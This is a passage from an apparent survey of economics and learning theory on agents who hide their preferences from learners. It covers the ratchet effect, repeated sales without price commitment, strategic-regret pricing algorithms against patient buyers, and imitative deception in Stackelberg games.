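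In simulations over 50 rounds, the radar had to give up more utility to remove more of the margin. The loss was about ten times smaller with a quadratic utility function than with one based on square roots. The method also works against a learner who sees the responses with random error and uses a statistical test. The radar then chooses responses that make the test more likely to wrongly reject the hypothesis that the radar is maximising a utility function.

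A similar method can hide an agent's resources. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), the learner knows the agent's utility function and tries to infer its budget constraint. The agent disguises the constraint by deliberately breaking it by small amounts. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the computer-science term for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

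Even when the radar removes the whole margin, its true utility function still fits the data, but only just. The disguise therefore works against a learner who favours functions that fit by a wide margin, but a learner who keeps every function that passes the test will also keep the true one.

Both papers also assume that the learner doesn't know about the disguise. If the learner knew that the shopper always moved halfway from her best basket towards equal amounts, it could work out from a basket of 3 and 1.5 that she wanted 4 and 1. Buying two of each fruit would still protect her if shoppers with other tastes did the same.

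## Buyers who hide what they would pay from a seller who learns

Because of the ratchet effect, a buyer who returns to the same seller may turn down a price they would otherwise accept, in order to pay less later. A refusal therefore no longer shows that the price was too high for them.

### The ratchet effect

Much of the early theory concerned workplaces and regulated industries, where agents hide how productive they are. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, mention garment workers at Levi's who hid stock to avoid looking too productive. Similarly, an electric utility that cuts its costs often loses the benefit once the regulator adjusts to the lower costs.

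Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole analysed the ratchet effect in 1985 for two types of agent and payments that rise linearly with performance. Laffont and Tirole allow a continuous range of types and any payment scheme. In their model, a regulator pays a firm for a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the firm's costs but cannot tell whether low costs come from efficiency or effort. It uses what it learns in the first period to set the payment for the second. It cannot commit to ignoring what it has learned, perhaps because one government cannot bind the next.

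Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme makes every type of firm reveal itself. A firm that revealed itself would make no profit in the second period. If it instead matched the costs of a slightly less efficient firm, it would have a first-order gain in the second period and only a second-order loss in the first, because its effort was already at the most profitable level. If the regulator paid efficient firms more up front for revealing themselves, a slightly less efficient firm could take the same payment and quit.

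If the regulator could commit in advance, it would offer the same scheme in both periods. Under a standard assumption about how efficiency varies between firms, each type of firm would then behave differently from every other type. If the regulator can't commit and firms differ only a little in efficiency, its best first-period scheme leads many types to behave alike.

### One buyer and two periods

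The same conflict arises when a seller offers a good that the buyer uses up each period, such as fresh fish. Suppose there are two periods, the good costs nothing to produce, and neither side discounts the future. The buyer values the good at v in both periods, and the seller knows only that v is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

If the buyer is myopic, they buy whenever the price is no higher than v. The seller opens at a price p of at least 1/2. After a purchase it knows that v is at least p, and its best price is p again. After a refusal it knows that v is below p, and its best price is p/2. Its expected revenue is

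2p(1 − p) + p²/4,

which is highest at p = 4/7, where revenue is also 4/7, or about 0.57. By learning from the first decision, the seller earns more than the 0.50 it would get by charging 1/2 in both periods.

A buyer who plans ahead and faces these prices can pay 4/7 twice or wait and pay 2/7 once. Buying twice is better only if 2v − 8/7 exceeds v − 2/7, so buyers with values between 4/7 and 6/7 now refuse the first offer. If the seller does not anticipate this, its revenue falls to 0.33.

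Opening at 1/2 does not work without a commitment. If the seller took decisions at face value, it would charge 1/2 again after a purchase and 1/4 after a refusal, and only buyers with values above 3/4 would buy at once. A seller who realised this would change the second prices to 3/4 and 3/8, and then only buyers with values above 7/8 would buy at once. The next round of reasoning raises that cutoff to 15/16. This continues until nobody buys in the first period and the seller earns 0.25 from the second.

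To find the equilibrium, let t be the value at which a buyer is indifferent between buying at the first price p and refusing it. After a purchase, the seller knows that v is at least t and charges t (or 1/2, if t is lower than that). A buyer with value t therefore gains nothing in the second period. After a refusal, v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t, so the seller charges t/2. Indifference requires

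t − p = t − t/2,

which gives p = t/2. If t is at least 1/2, the seller's revenue is

(t/2)(1 − t) + t(1 − t) + (t/2)² = (3/2)t − (5/4)t².

The three terms on the left are the revenue from first-period sales, from second-period sales to buyers who bought in the first period, and from second-period sales to buyers who refused in the first period. Revenue is highest at t = 0.6, where the first-period price is 0.3 and total revenue is 0.45. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) gives the same solution.

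| Buyer | Seller | First price | Price after a purchase | Price after a refusal | Revenue | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Learns | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Foresighted | Expects a myopic buyer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Foresighted | Commits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Foresighted | Cannot commit | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

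In the last case, a buyer who values the good at 0.59 refuses to buy it at a price of 0.30. A naive seller would estimate that buyers who refuse value the good at 0.15 on average, when the true average is 0.30. The seller corrects for this but still loses a tenth of the revenue it could earn with commitment. Buyers gain more than the seller loses because more of them get the good at least once.

Devanur and colleagues, drawing on 1984 work by David Baron and David Besanko, show why a seller without commitment cannot earn more than 0.50 over the two periods. Suppose some equilibrium earned more than 0.25 per period on average. A seller with only one period could then ask the buyer for their value, pick one of the two periods at random, and impose the outcome that a buyer with that value would get in that period. The buyer would have no reason to lie, because pretending to have a different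 value brought no gain in the original equilibrium. The one-period seller would therefore earn more than 0.25, which is impossible because no selling method can earn more than that in one period.

### Many periods

With more periods, a buyer has more to lose by revealing a high value. Suppose again that half the buyers value the good at 10 and half at 4. If the seller could commit, it would charge 10 every time and earn 5 per buyer in each period. Without commitment, a high-value buyer who reveals their value pays 10 from then on, while one who hides it pays 4 and saves 6 each time. With three periods still to come, hiding is worth 18. To persuade high-value buyers to reveal themselves today, the seller would have to give them the good plus 8 in cash. Low-value buyers would also accept that offer and never come back, so it would not separate the groups.

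Hart and Tirole analysed this two-value case in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), and Klaus Schmidt extended the analysis to any finite list of values in 1993. Devanur and colleagues explain that the seller charges the lowest possible value in every period except the last few, however long the relationship lasts. In the shop example, the seller earns about 4 per period instead of 5. If the lowest value were close to zero, the seller would earn almost nothing until near the end.

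With a continuous range of values, even a three-period game has no equilibrium in which buyers above a cutoff buy and the rest refuse. A buyer whose value t is exactly at the first cutoff would gain t − p by buying at the first price p, and then nothing, because later prices would be at least t. Devanur and colleagues show that by refusing, this buyer could get the good in the second period for no more than p, and again in the third for less than t. Refusing is therefore strictly better, but a buyer at the cutoff would have to be indifferent between buying and refusing.

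When the relationship has no fixed end, an extreme equilibrium can arise in which the seller gives the good away in every period, every buyer takes it, and the seller learns nothing. If the seller ever asked for a positive price, all buyers would refuse, because the seller would assume that anyone who paid had the highest possible value, 1, and would charge 1 from then on. A buyer with value v who accepted a price p would therefore gain v − p today and nothing later. If each period counts for at least half as much as the one before, the free goods the buyer would give up are worth at least v, so refusing is better. The seller cannot gain by charging, because nobody would pay.

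Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, credit this *no-learning equilibrium* to Devanur and colleagues. It depends on the seller making a drastic inference, that a buyer who pays even a penny has the highest possible value. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers*, find that other equilibria can produce almost any revenue, but only the no-learning equilibrium satisfies the extra conditions they consider natural. One is that the seller never charges a price outside the range of values it still considers possible.

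### When some buyers do not look ahead

Real buyers differ in how well they anticipate a seller's response. In the lottery-ticket experiment, for example, people shaded their answers about risk but hardly changed those about films. Patel and colleagues therefore model a mix of *sophisticated* buyers, who plan ahead, and *naive* buyers, who buy whenever the price is no higher than their value. The seller cannot tell the two apart.

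In general, a sophisticated buyer is indifferent in the first of two periods when

t − p + max(t − p_A, 0) = t − p_R,

where p_A is the price after a purchase and p_R is the average price after a refusal. The earlier equilibrium satisfies this, since with t = p_A = 0.6 and p = p_R = 0.3 both sides equal 0.3.

The next table applies Patel and colleagues' formulas to the two-period example. The cutoff is the lowest value at which a sophisticated buyer accepts the first price.

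| Share of sophisticated buyers | First price | Cutoff | Price after a purchase | Average price after a refusal | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.571 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.471 |
| 64% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.436 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.450 |

When most buyers are naive, the seller opens with a high price and cuts it after a refusal. Once about 37% of buyers are sophisticated, the seller earns less than it would by fixing the price at 1/2. At about 63%, it switches to a low opening price and raises it after a purchase. Revenue is lowest at the switch and rises slightly as the share of sophisticated buyers grows further.

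Revenue rises even though naive buyers pay slightly more on average than sophisticated ones. At a share of 64%, naive buyers pay an average of 0.439 and sophisticated buyers 0.435, but both pay less than the 0.450 the seller would get per buyer if all were sophisticated.

This happens because a refusal is more likely to come from a buyer with a low value when some buyers are naive. If all buyers are sophisticated, many of those who refuse 0.30 have values well above it. With naive buyers present, the seller is more tempted to cut the price after a refusal. Sophisticated buyers then gain more by waiting, so the seller has to lower its opening price to sell to them at all. After a refusal, the seller randomises between 0.24, which some naive buyers will pay, and 0.30, which only sophisticated buyers will pay.

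Patel and colleagues prove that revenue rises with sophistication in this way for a broad class of value distributions, as long as nearly all buyers are already sophisticated. They also show that the effect depends on the seller being unable to commit to all its prices in advance. A seller who could do so would never gain from having more sophisticated buyers.

### How naive buyers can restore learning

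Naive buyers can help the seller over a long relationship. If any buyers are naive, the no-learning equilibrium breaks down, because the seller can earn something by charging a positive price, whatever sophisticated buyers do.

Patel and colleagues construct another equilibrium in an example where values of 1, 10 and 20 are equally likely and only a tiny share of buyers are naive. Each period counts for two-thirds as much as the one before, so a gain of 1 in every future period is worth 2 today. The seller first charges 2, then charges 10 forever if the buyer accepts or 1 forever if the buyer refuses. A sophisticated buyer with a value of 20 gets 18 + 2 × 10 = 38 by accepting and 2 × 19 = 38 by refusing, so they are willing to accept. A sophisticated buyer with a value of 10 gets 8 by accepting and 18 by refusing, so they refuse.

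After a purchase, the seller knows that a sophisticated buyer must have a value of 20, but it charges only 10 because sophisticated buyers would refuse anything higher. A buyer who refused 20 would look like a naive buyer with a value of 10, and would pay 10 from then on. High-value buyers are willing to reveal themselves because they expect this low price later. The seller earns a total of 8.7, compared with 3 in the no-learning equilibrium and 20 with commitment.

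To extend the result to other distributions of values, Patel and colleagues require an equilibrium to meet two conditions for as long as the buyer could still be naive:

- The seller always charges a price within the range of values that a naive buyer could have, given past decisions.
- The seller always expects to earn at least as much as it would if every buyer paid the lowest value in that range for ever.

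These conditions let the seller test buyers. Suppose each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before, and the seller asks slightly more than p and then, if the buyer refuses, asks p. A naive buyer who refused the first price and accepted the second must have a value between the two, so later prices stay close to p. Accepting is therefore worth about (v − p)/(1 − δ) to a sophisticated buyer. Refusing is worth at most δv/(1 − δ), the value of getting the good free from the next period on. Every buyer with a value above p/(1 − δ) therefore accepts one of the two prices, and the seller earns at least

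(δ/(1 − δ)) · p · (share of buyers with values above p/(1 − δ)).

If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and δ = 2/3, the best choice is p = 1/6, which buyers with values above 1/2 accept. This guarantees the seller a total of 0.17, or 22% of the 0.75 that a seller with commitment would earn from sophisticated buyers. The guarantee is the same however few naive buyers there are.

The guarantee weakens as people become more patient. In this example the guaranteed fraction is δ(1 − δ), which is 9% for δ = 0.9 and about 1% for δ = 0.99. The guarantee also covers only equilibria that meet both conditions. Patel and colleagues note that the equilibrium in their three-value example survives, with minor changes, even when no buyers are naive. Immorlica and colleagues would rule it out in that case, because the seller charges 10 to someone it knows to have a value of 20. The prediction about whether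 a seller facing only sophisticated buyers will learn therefore depends on which equilibria one considers reasonable.

### Values that change over time

A buyer whose tastes may change has less reason to hide them, since what the seller learns today will be less useful tomorrow. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (Banchio and Yang, 2021) studies this case over two periods, assuming that a buyer with a higher value today is likely to have a higher value tomorrow. It finds that the seller may learn something but earns no more than it would by posting both prices in advance.

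If the buyer's value changes over time, a seller who can commit to future prices could profit by setting a lower second price after a purchase than after a refusal, as a loyalty discount does. But after a purchase, the seller knows that the buyer's value is probably high and wants to raise the price. Without commitment, the seller would therefore do the opposite of what is most profitable, and equal prices are the best available compromise. Banchio and Yang note that customers have brought class actions over loyalty schemes at AutoZone, Staples and AT&T, which suggests that even an explicit promise of better terms may not be fully credible. Their result does not hold when a high value today makes a low value tomorrow more likely. The seller may then profit from changing its prices even without commitment.

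### Limited promises

Some sellers can make part of the commitment. Telephone companies, for example, offer contracts that fix the price for a year or two. Devanur and colleagues study a seller who promises not to raise the price after a purchase but can still lower it after a refusal. They think a promise never to lower the price is much harder to keep, because a price cut benefits both sides when the buyer would otherwise refuse.

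The promise has no effect on revenue in the two-period example. A buyer who accepts p now pays it twice, so a buyer with value t is indifferent when 2(t − p) = t/2, or p = 3t/4. The seller again does best with t = 0.6, which gives a first price of 0.45. Frequent buyers pay 0.90 for two units, as they did when the prices were 0.30 and 0.60, and revenue is still 0.45.

The promise becomes valuable in longer relationships. Solving the equations of Devanur and colleagues for evenly spread values shows that if the seller earns R over some number of periods, one more period adds

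1 / (4(1 + R)).

Total revenue therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods. Over 100 periods the seller earns about 6.2. With full commitment it would earn 25, and with no commitment its revenue would stop growing after the first few periods.

A seller might also bind itself by handing its prices to an algorithm that it cannot change later.

### Learning less on purpose

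If a seller cannot promise to ignore what it learns, it may be able to avoid learning it. In the two-period example, a seller that never saw the first decision would charge 1/2 both times, and buyers would have no reason to refuse a price they were willing to pay. Revenue would be 0.50, the same as with commitment.

Anonymity provides this protection automatically. Liang's course handout *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* summarises Hart and Tirole's comparison of renting out a good each period with selling a durable good once. If buyers are anonymous, renting earns as much without commitment as with it. If the seller can recognise them, renting without commitment earns less than selling outright, because a buyer who pays only once need not worry about later prices. Selling outright still earns less than full commitment, since buyers may wait for the price to fall.

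Charging everyone the same price also limits how much a buyer's decision can be used against them. Immorlica and colleagues show that a seller with several buyers can earn a fixed fraction of the commitment revenue by offering them all one price, which starts low and rises gradually to reveal who has a high value. If supply is unlimited and the seller can set a separate price for each buyer, revenue collapses again in every equilibrium with a sufficiently natural structure, so the ability to personalise prices can make the seller worse off.

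Many firms see a score that summarises a consumer's past purchases instead of the purchases themselves. In the model of Bonatti and Cisternas (2020), a consumer whose tastes drift over time buys from a series of firms that set prices using such a score. A higher score leads to higher prices, so the consumer buys less to lower it. Firms profit more from a score that gives recent purchases less weight, relative to older ones, than the most accurate prediction from the same data does. As in the linear model, the lower weight reduces manipulation, so purchases reveal more about the consumer's tastes.

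A firm can also limit what it learns by offering fewer products. *Purchase history and product personalization* (Doval and Skreta, 2022) studies a firm that first sells a product in several qualities and later sells an add-on, as a printer manufacturer sells ink. Customers who want a better printer are more likely to value the ink highly. If the firm could commit to ink prices in advance, it would charge everyone the same price for ink and offer a full range of printers. Because it can't, it drops some printers so that customers with different tastes choose the same one.

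The printers the firm drops depend on the ink price it would like to maintain. Suppose each customer values the ink at 10 or 4, so the firm charges 10 to any group in which more than 40% have the high value. Light users make up 60% of customers, and 10% of them have the high value. Moderate and heavy users make up 20% each, with high-value shares of 50% and 80%. The overall share is 32%, so a committed firm would charge everyone 4. If moderate users had their own model, the firm would charge them 10 for ink, and they would hesitate to buy that model. If the firm drops the mid-range model and moderate users buy the basic one, the high-value share among basic-model buyers is only 20%, and the ink price stays at 4 for both groups. Heavy users keep their own model and pay 10 for ink, because the firm would lose more than it gained by depriving them of a suitable printer.

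Doval and Skreta find that when a firm able to commit would charge the high ink price, a firm that cannot commit drops its cheapest printers instead. More customers then buy the lowest remaining quality, so buying it no longer proves that a customer has a low value for ink. In this case, both the firm and its customers are worse off than they would be with commitment.

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner who watches a noisy measure of an agent's performance and decides when to end the relationship. The agent can secretly inflate the measure at a cost. A more precise measure would help the learner if the agent's behaviour stayed the same, but it also changes how much the agent manipulates, so too much precision can slow learning and harm the learner. As both sides become extremely patient, the learner gets no useful information from the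 measure.

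## Learning algorithms that face patient agents

A seller who sets prices with an algorithm that it cannot change later has the commitment that sellers in the repeated-sales models lacked. But a buyer who knows the algorithm can work out how accepting or rejecting each price will affect later prices, and can act strategically from the first round.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, note that online ad exchanges sell space on web pages through automated auctions, many of which attract only one bidder. Such an auction amounts to a posted price, because the seller sets a minimum and the bidder either meets it or does not. One advertiser may face thousands of these prices a day, which gives the seller many responses to learn from and the advertiser a strong reason to distort them.

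### Why low regret is not enough

Designers of learning algorithms usually aim for low regret, which in pricing means earning nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned from the recorded answers. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

This guarantee does not protect the seller against a buyer who plans ahead. For example, a buyer might value each good at 0.80 but refuse every price above 0.05. The best fixed price in hindsight is then 0.05, because any higher price would have earned nothing. A no-regret algorithm therefore ends up charging about 0.05, and the lower its regret, the sooner it reaches that price. The seller then earns about 0.75 less per round than the buyer would have been willing to pay.

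Amin and colleagues propose a different measure, *strategic regret*:

T · p* · P(v ≥ p*) − expected revenue.

Here T is the number of rounds, v is the buyer's value, and p* is the price that a seller who knew the distribution of values would charge to earn the most. The first term is the revenue from charging p* in every round to a buyer who accepts whenever the price is no higher than their value. In the example, the algorithm's strategic regret is 0.75 per round. Like Stackelberg regret in classification, this measure accounts for how agents would have changed their behavior under another rule.

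Strategic regret depends on how patient the buyer is. The buyer gives round t a weight γₜ, which never rises over time, and the sum of these weights is the *buyer's horizon*, T_γ. When each round counts for a constant fraction γ of the one before, the horizon in a long game is close to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Amin and colleagues argue that buyers of advertising are often much less patient than sellers. A film studio has little use for advertising space long after the film's release, and a shop that wants to reach people who have just looked at its products must do so quickly.

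### Lowering the price slowly

Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm called Monotone for a buyer who has the same value in every round. Monotone starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a number β slightly below 1 after every refusal, and leaves it unchanged after a purchase. They prove that once the buyer starts buying, they never stop, so the buyer's only decision is when to start.

In a long game, a buyer who starts at price p gains (v − p)T_γ in total. Refusing once more and then buying gives γ(v − βp)T_γ. The buyer therefore starts as soon as

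p ≤ v / (1 + γ(1 − β)T_γ).

A smaller price cut makes refusing less attractive, but the price then takes longer to reach a level the buyer will accept. Amin and colleagues balance these effects by setting β = √T/(1 + √T), which does not require knowing how patient the buyer is. With 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. The table applies the formula to a buyer with a value of 0.80.

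| Buyer's horizon | Highest price the buyer accepts | Rounds refused | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 32 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 92 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 263 | 91% |

Most of the loss comes from the low price in later rounds, and very little from the refusals themselves. In general, Monotone's strategic regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T_γ√T, where T_γ is the buyer's horizon. The average loss per round therefore approaches zero if T_γ grows more slowly than √T.

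### Separating questions from rewards

A second algorithm, Phased, handles values that vary randomly from round to round. It chooses from a fixed list of prices and works in phases, each twice as long as the last. It starts each phase by offering every price on the list an equal number of times. For the rest of the phase, it charges whichever price earned the most in those trials.

The buyer has no reason to lie in the second part of a phase, because the algorithm never uses those answers. Lying during exploration can bring a lower price later in the phase. But one false answer among many barely changes the totals, and a buyer who lies often enough to lower the price must first forgo many good purchases. Exploration therefore has to last longer than the statistics alone would require.

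The algorithm tries each price about L^α times in a phase of L rounds, where the seller chooses α between 0 and 1. With ten prices and α = 1/2, exploration takes up 31% of a phase of 1,024 rounds but only 1% of a phase of about a million. Apart from logarithmic factors, strategic regret grows at most as

T^α + T_γ^(1/α).

A higher α means more exploration, which costs revenue but protects against more patient buyers. If the buyer's horizon grows as the fourth root of T, the best choice is α = 1/2, and the bound grows as √T.

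This result requires that a small change in price never cause a large change in the chance of a sale. Otherwise, two nearly equal prices could earn very different revenues, and the buyer would lose almost nothing by steering the seller to the worse one.

### A limit for every algorithm

Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer. Learning fails when the buyer is as patient as the seller and does not discount the future, because T_γ then equals T and the seller loses a fixed share of revenue however long the game lasts.

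The proof turns the repeated game into a single sale in which the buyer has no reason to lie, as in the earlier argument about sellers without commitment. But here the seller picks a round at random, weighting each round as the buyer does.

No method of selling a single item can earn nearly the full value from every buyer. If values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average value is 0.5, but no selling method earns more than 0.25 on average, so the seller loses at least 0.25 for at least one value. Amin and colleagues show that strategic regret in the repeated game is at least T_γ times the loss in the single sale, which gives a lower bound of T_γ/4. They report a constant of 1/12 because they use a looser estimate.

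A seller can easily learn about a patient buyer's values but has difficulty using that information. If the seller draws every price at random, regardless of past answers, the buyer has no reason to lie and the seller soon learns the distribution of values. But if the seller later starts to use what it has learned, a fully patient buyer can adjust their answers in advance to cancel the advantage.

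### Faster learning when the value is fixed

Later algorithms greatly reduced the loss from impatient buyers with a fixed value. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) compares how fast the loss grows under each algorithm. The last column gives each growth rate at a million rounds, without constants, some of which depend on the buyer's patience.

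| Algorithm | Growth of strategic regret | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | √T | 1,000 |
| PFS (Mohri and colleagues) | log T · log log T | 36 |
| PRRFES (Drutsa's earlier algorithm) | log log T | 2.6 |
| Drutsa's 2017 algorithm | log log T | 2.6 |

The last rate is the best possible, because no algorithm can do better even against a buyer who never plans ahead.

PFS speeds up the search by discouraging false refusals. After a refusal, it repeats the same price for several rounds before lowering it, so a buyer who lies gives up several purchases. It also needs the number of rounds in advance.

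Without that knowledge, an algorithm cannot safely treat a refusal as final. For example, a seller might open at 0.50, never again charge more than a refused price, and never again charge less than an accepted one. A buyer with a value of 0.51 and a horizon of 10 can then gain at most 0.10 in total by accepting. If a refusal lowers the price to 0.25, the buyer gains more than that from the next purchase alone. The buyer therefore refuses, and the seller loses at least 0.01 in every round from then on. Repeating the price after a refusal does not solve this, because a buyer whose value is even closer to 0.50 would still refuse.

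PRRFES avoids this permanent loss by sometimes returning to prices higher than one the buyer has refused. Drutsa thought this might confuse buyers and designed the 2017 algorithm never to lower its price, though a refusal can keep the price from rising.

### Making answers count late

Monotone and Phased both limit what an agent can gain from one false answer. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general method in which the learner waits D rounds before using any answer. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the agent, the rounds after the delay are together worth at most γ^D·T_γ today, so the agent will never give up more than that now to influence the learner later.

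To keep the sacrifice below a small number ε, the learner needs a delay of about

D = T_γ log(T_γ/ε).

With ε = 0.01, this is 70 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 922 rounds for γ = 0.99. In pricing, the buyer then misleads the seller only when the price is within 0.01 of the buyer's value, so each answer is accurate to within 0.01.

In other settings, a nearly truthful answer can still be badly misleading. Suppose a defender divides guards among several targets and an attacker is almost indifferent between two of them. The attacker loses very little by attacking the slightly worse one, but doing so may give the defender a completely wrong idea of which targets are attractive. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore design a search method called Clinch that tolerates such errors. The number of trials it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets. For the best previous method, it grew with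 the cube of the number of targets, even against attackers who did not plan ahead.

Waiting also slows learning. The simplest way to implement a delay of D rounds is to run D copies of an algorithm in rotation, so that each copy gets its last answer before its next turn, but this can multiply regret by D. In several settings, planning a batch of varied trials in advance works better. For pricing, regret then grows roughly as √T + T_γ, so the buyer's patience adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. For classification with d features, the regret bound is about T_γ^(1/4)·√d·T^(3/4).

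These guarantees assume that the learner knows how patient the agents are. For pricing and defending targets, Haghtalab and colleagues also give a version without this assumption, which tries several delays in parallel but has a larger loss. The learner must also keep its promise to ignore recent answers. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that a third party could enforce the delay by holding the answers back.

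### Making answers count little

A learner can instead limit how much any one answer affects its decisions. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) studies a seller who sets a price each day before a bidder arrives. A bidder who bids at least that price gets the good and pays the price, not the bid, so the bidder has no reason to lie if only that day matters.

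Suppose the seller charges whatever price would have earned the most from past bids. A bidder with a value of 0.40 who faces a price of 0.50 will not buy today, so the bidder loses nothing by bidding zero, which lowers later prices. A bidder with a value of 0.90 can get the good by bidding exactly 0.50, which hides the higher value. If bidders return often enough to care about later prices, the price may fall almost to zero.

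Huang and colleagues occasionally choose the price at random, which makes large lies costly, and they add noise so that no single bid has much influence on later prices.

For example, the seller might set the price to a random multiple of 0.1 on 10% of days. A bidder who bids more than 0.2 below their value then risks missing a good purchase, because the random price may fall between the bid and the value. The expected loss is at least 0.0005, which is enough to deter such a low bid if its later benefit is smaller.

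The algorithm limits the later benefit of a lie with techniques from *differential privacy*, which adds noise so that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. A parameter ε limits this change, and a bidder who appears on at most τ days can gain at most about 2ετ from a lie. For a bidder who appears on ten days, setting ε = 0.000025 limits the gain to about 0.0005.

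The algorithm keeps a running total of what each price would have earned, and normally charges the price with the highest noisy total. It computes each noisy total by adding noise to sums over blocks of days, then adding those sums together. For example, the total for the first 14 days combines the noisy sums for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters only a few blocks, so this method needs much less noise than adding separate noise to each day's total, where an early bid enters every later total.

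Differential privacy alone does not guarantee that a bid has little influence, because later bids depend on the prices that earlier bids produced. Huang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that bidders see only their own results. A false bid can then affect other bidders only through the noisy sums.

Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) if bidders are impatient or each one appears on only a small fraction of days. The earlier limit on learning does not apply in the second case, because even a perfectly patient bidder gains little from lower prices on days when they are absent. But learning is slow. In the example, keeping the average loss to around 0.1 per day takes on the order of 100,000 days, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

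### Pretending to be another type

A patient agent who deals with the learner throughout can consistently imitate an agent with different preferences. Suppose a seller tries various prices to estimate a buyer's value, then permanently charges 80% of that estimate. A buyer with a value of 10 who answers truthfully will face a price of 8 and gain 2 per purchase. If the buyer instead refuses every trial price above 5, the seller will charge 4 and the buyer will gain 6 per purchase. The buyer misses some purchases during the trial, but this matters little if the trial is short. The buyer's answers are all consistent with a value of 5, so checking them for consistency cannot expose the lie.

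Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this *imitative deception* in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. In their main example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher raids one of them. The ranger gains 1 for catching the poacher in area 1 or 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if the raid succeeds. A caught poacher loses 1. If the raid succeeds, a type-A poacher gains 3 in area 1 or 1/3 in area 2, while a type-B poacher gains 1 in either area. The two types are equally likely.

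Against type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an expected payoff of 0. Against type B, the ranger does best by splitting the time equally. A type-A poacher who behaves like type B therefore faces the equal split, raids area 1 and earns 1 on average.

The ranger can prevent this with a menu that fixes in advance how to treat each apparent type. The patrols stay almost the same, but if the poacher appears to be type B, the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type B then prefers to raid area 2. A type A pretending to be type B must do the same, which gives an expected payoff of −1/3, so type A does better by being honest.

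| Situation | Ranger's payoff from type A | Ranger's payoff from type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poacher is truthful | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Poacher deceives a trusting ranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranger uses the menu | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

The menu works because the two types want different things. A menu helps the seller much less, because every buyer prefers the lowest price on offer. If half the buyers value the good at 5 and half at 10, no menu earns more than 5 per buyer on average, and the seller can earn that by charging everyone 5.

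The menu also depends on the agent continuing to act like the type it appeared to be after learning ends. A type-A poacher would still gain by lying if he could return to area 1 once the ranger had settled on the equal split. Gan and colleagues leave this case to later work, though they expect that a menu could still do at least as well as the best single plan for all types.

Gan and colleagues prove that when there are many types, even a rough approximation to the best menu is NP-hard to compute. The problem becomes manageable if the number of types is small, or if the learner may use lotteries over plans and requires that no type gain by lying.

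Deception did much less damage in simulations than in the worst cases. In randomly generated games, a learner that trusted deceptive agents usually earned nearly as much as it would have from truthful ones. Losses grew with the number of possible types and were clearer when some types were more opposed to the learner than others.

One reason for the small average loss is that deception sometimes helps the learner. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where the learner must commit to an action first, each side gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, but the agent does best by defecting against a cooperator. The learner therefore defects, and both get −2. If the agent convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation and keeps acting that way, the learner cooperates and both get −1.

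### Inventing a type

The learner in these examples has a list of plausible types, which limits how an agent can mislead it. If the seller knows that every buyer has a value of 5 or 10, no buyer can convincingly pretend to have a value of 1. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) removes this limit and lets the agent invent any payoffs.

They prove that the agent can then bring about any outcome that gives the learner at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the agent does. The agent does this by acting as if it had payoffs that would make it respond badly for the learner to any plan the learner might prefer. A seller's maximin payoff is zero, because the buyer can always refuse. A buyer with a value of 10 could therefore bring the price down almost to zero, like the buyer who refused every price above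 0.05.

The agent can compute the best false payoffs efficiently. Several plans may look equally good to the learner under those payoffs, and it might not choose the one the agent wants. Unless the learner's own payoffs contain certain exact ties, the agent can make the desired outcome the learner's only best choice by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of payoff.

Birmpas and colleagues note that a menu could in principle limit the damage here too, but the learner would need an entry for every payoff the agent might invent. They consider finding the best such menu very challenging and leave it open, along with the question of how much the agent could gain if its invented payoffs had to stay close to its true ones.

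### Misreporting to one's own software

People increasingly leave repeated decisions, such as bidding for advertising, to learning software. The user enters a value or a cost, and the program learns how to act on it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users can often gain by lying to their own program about that value or cost.

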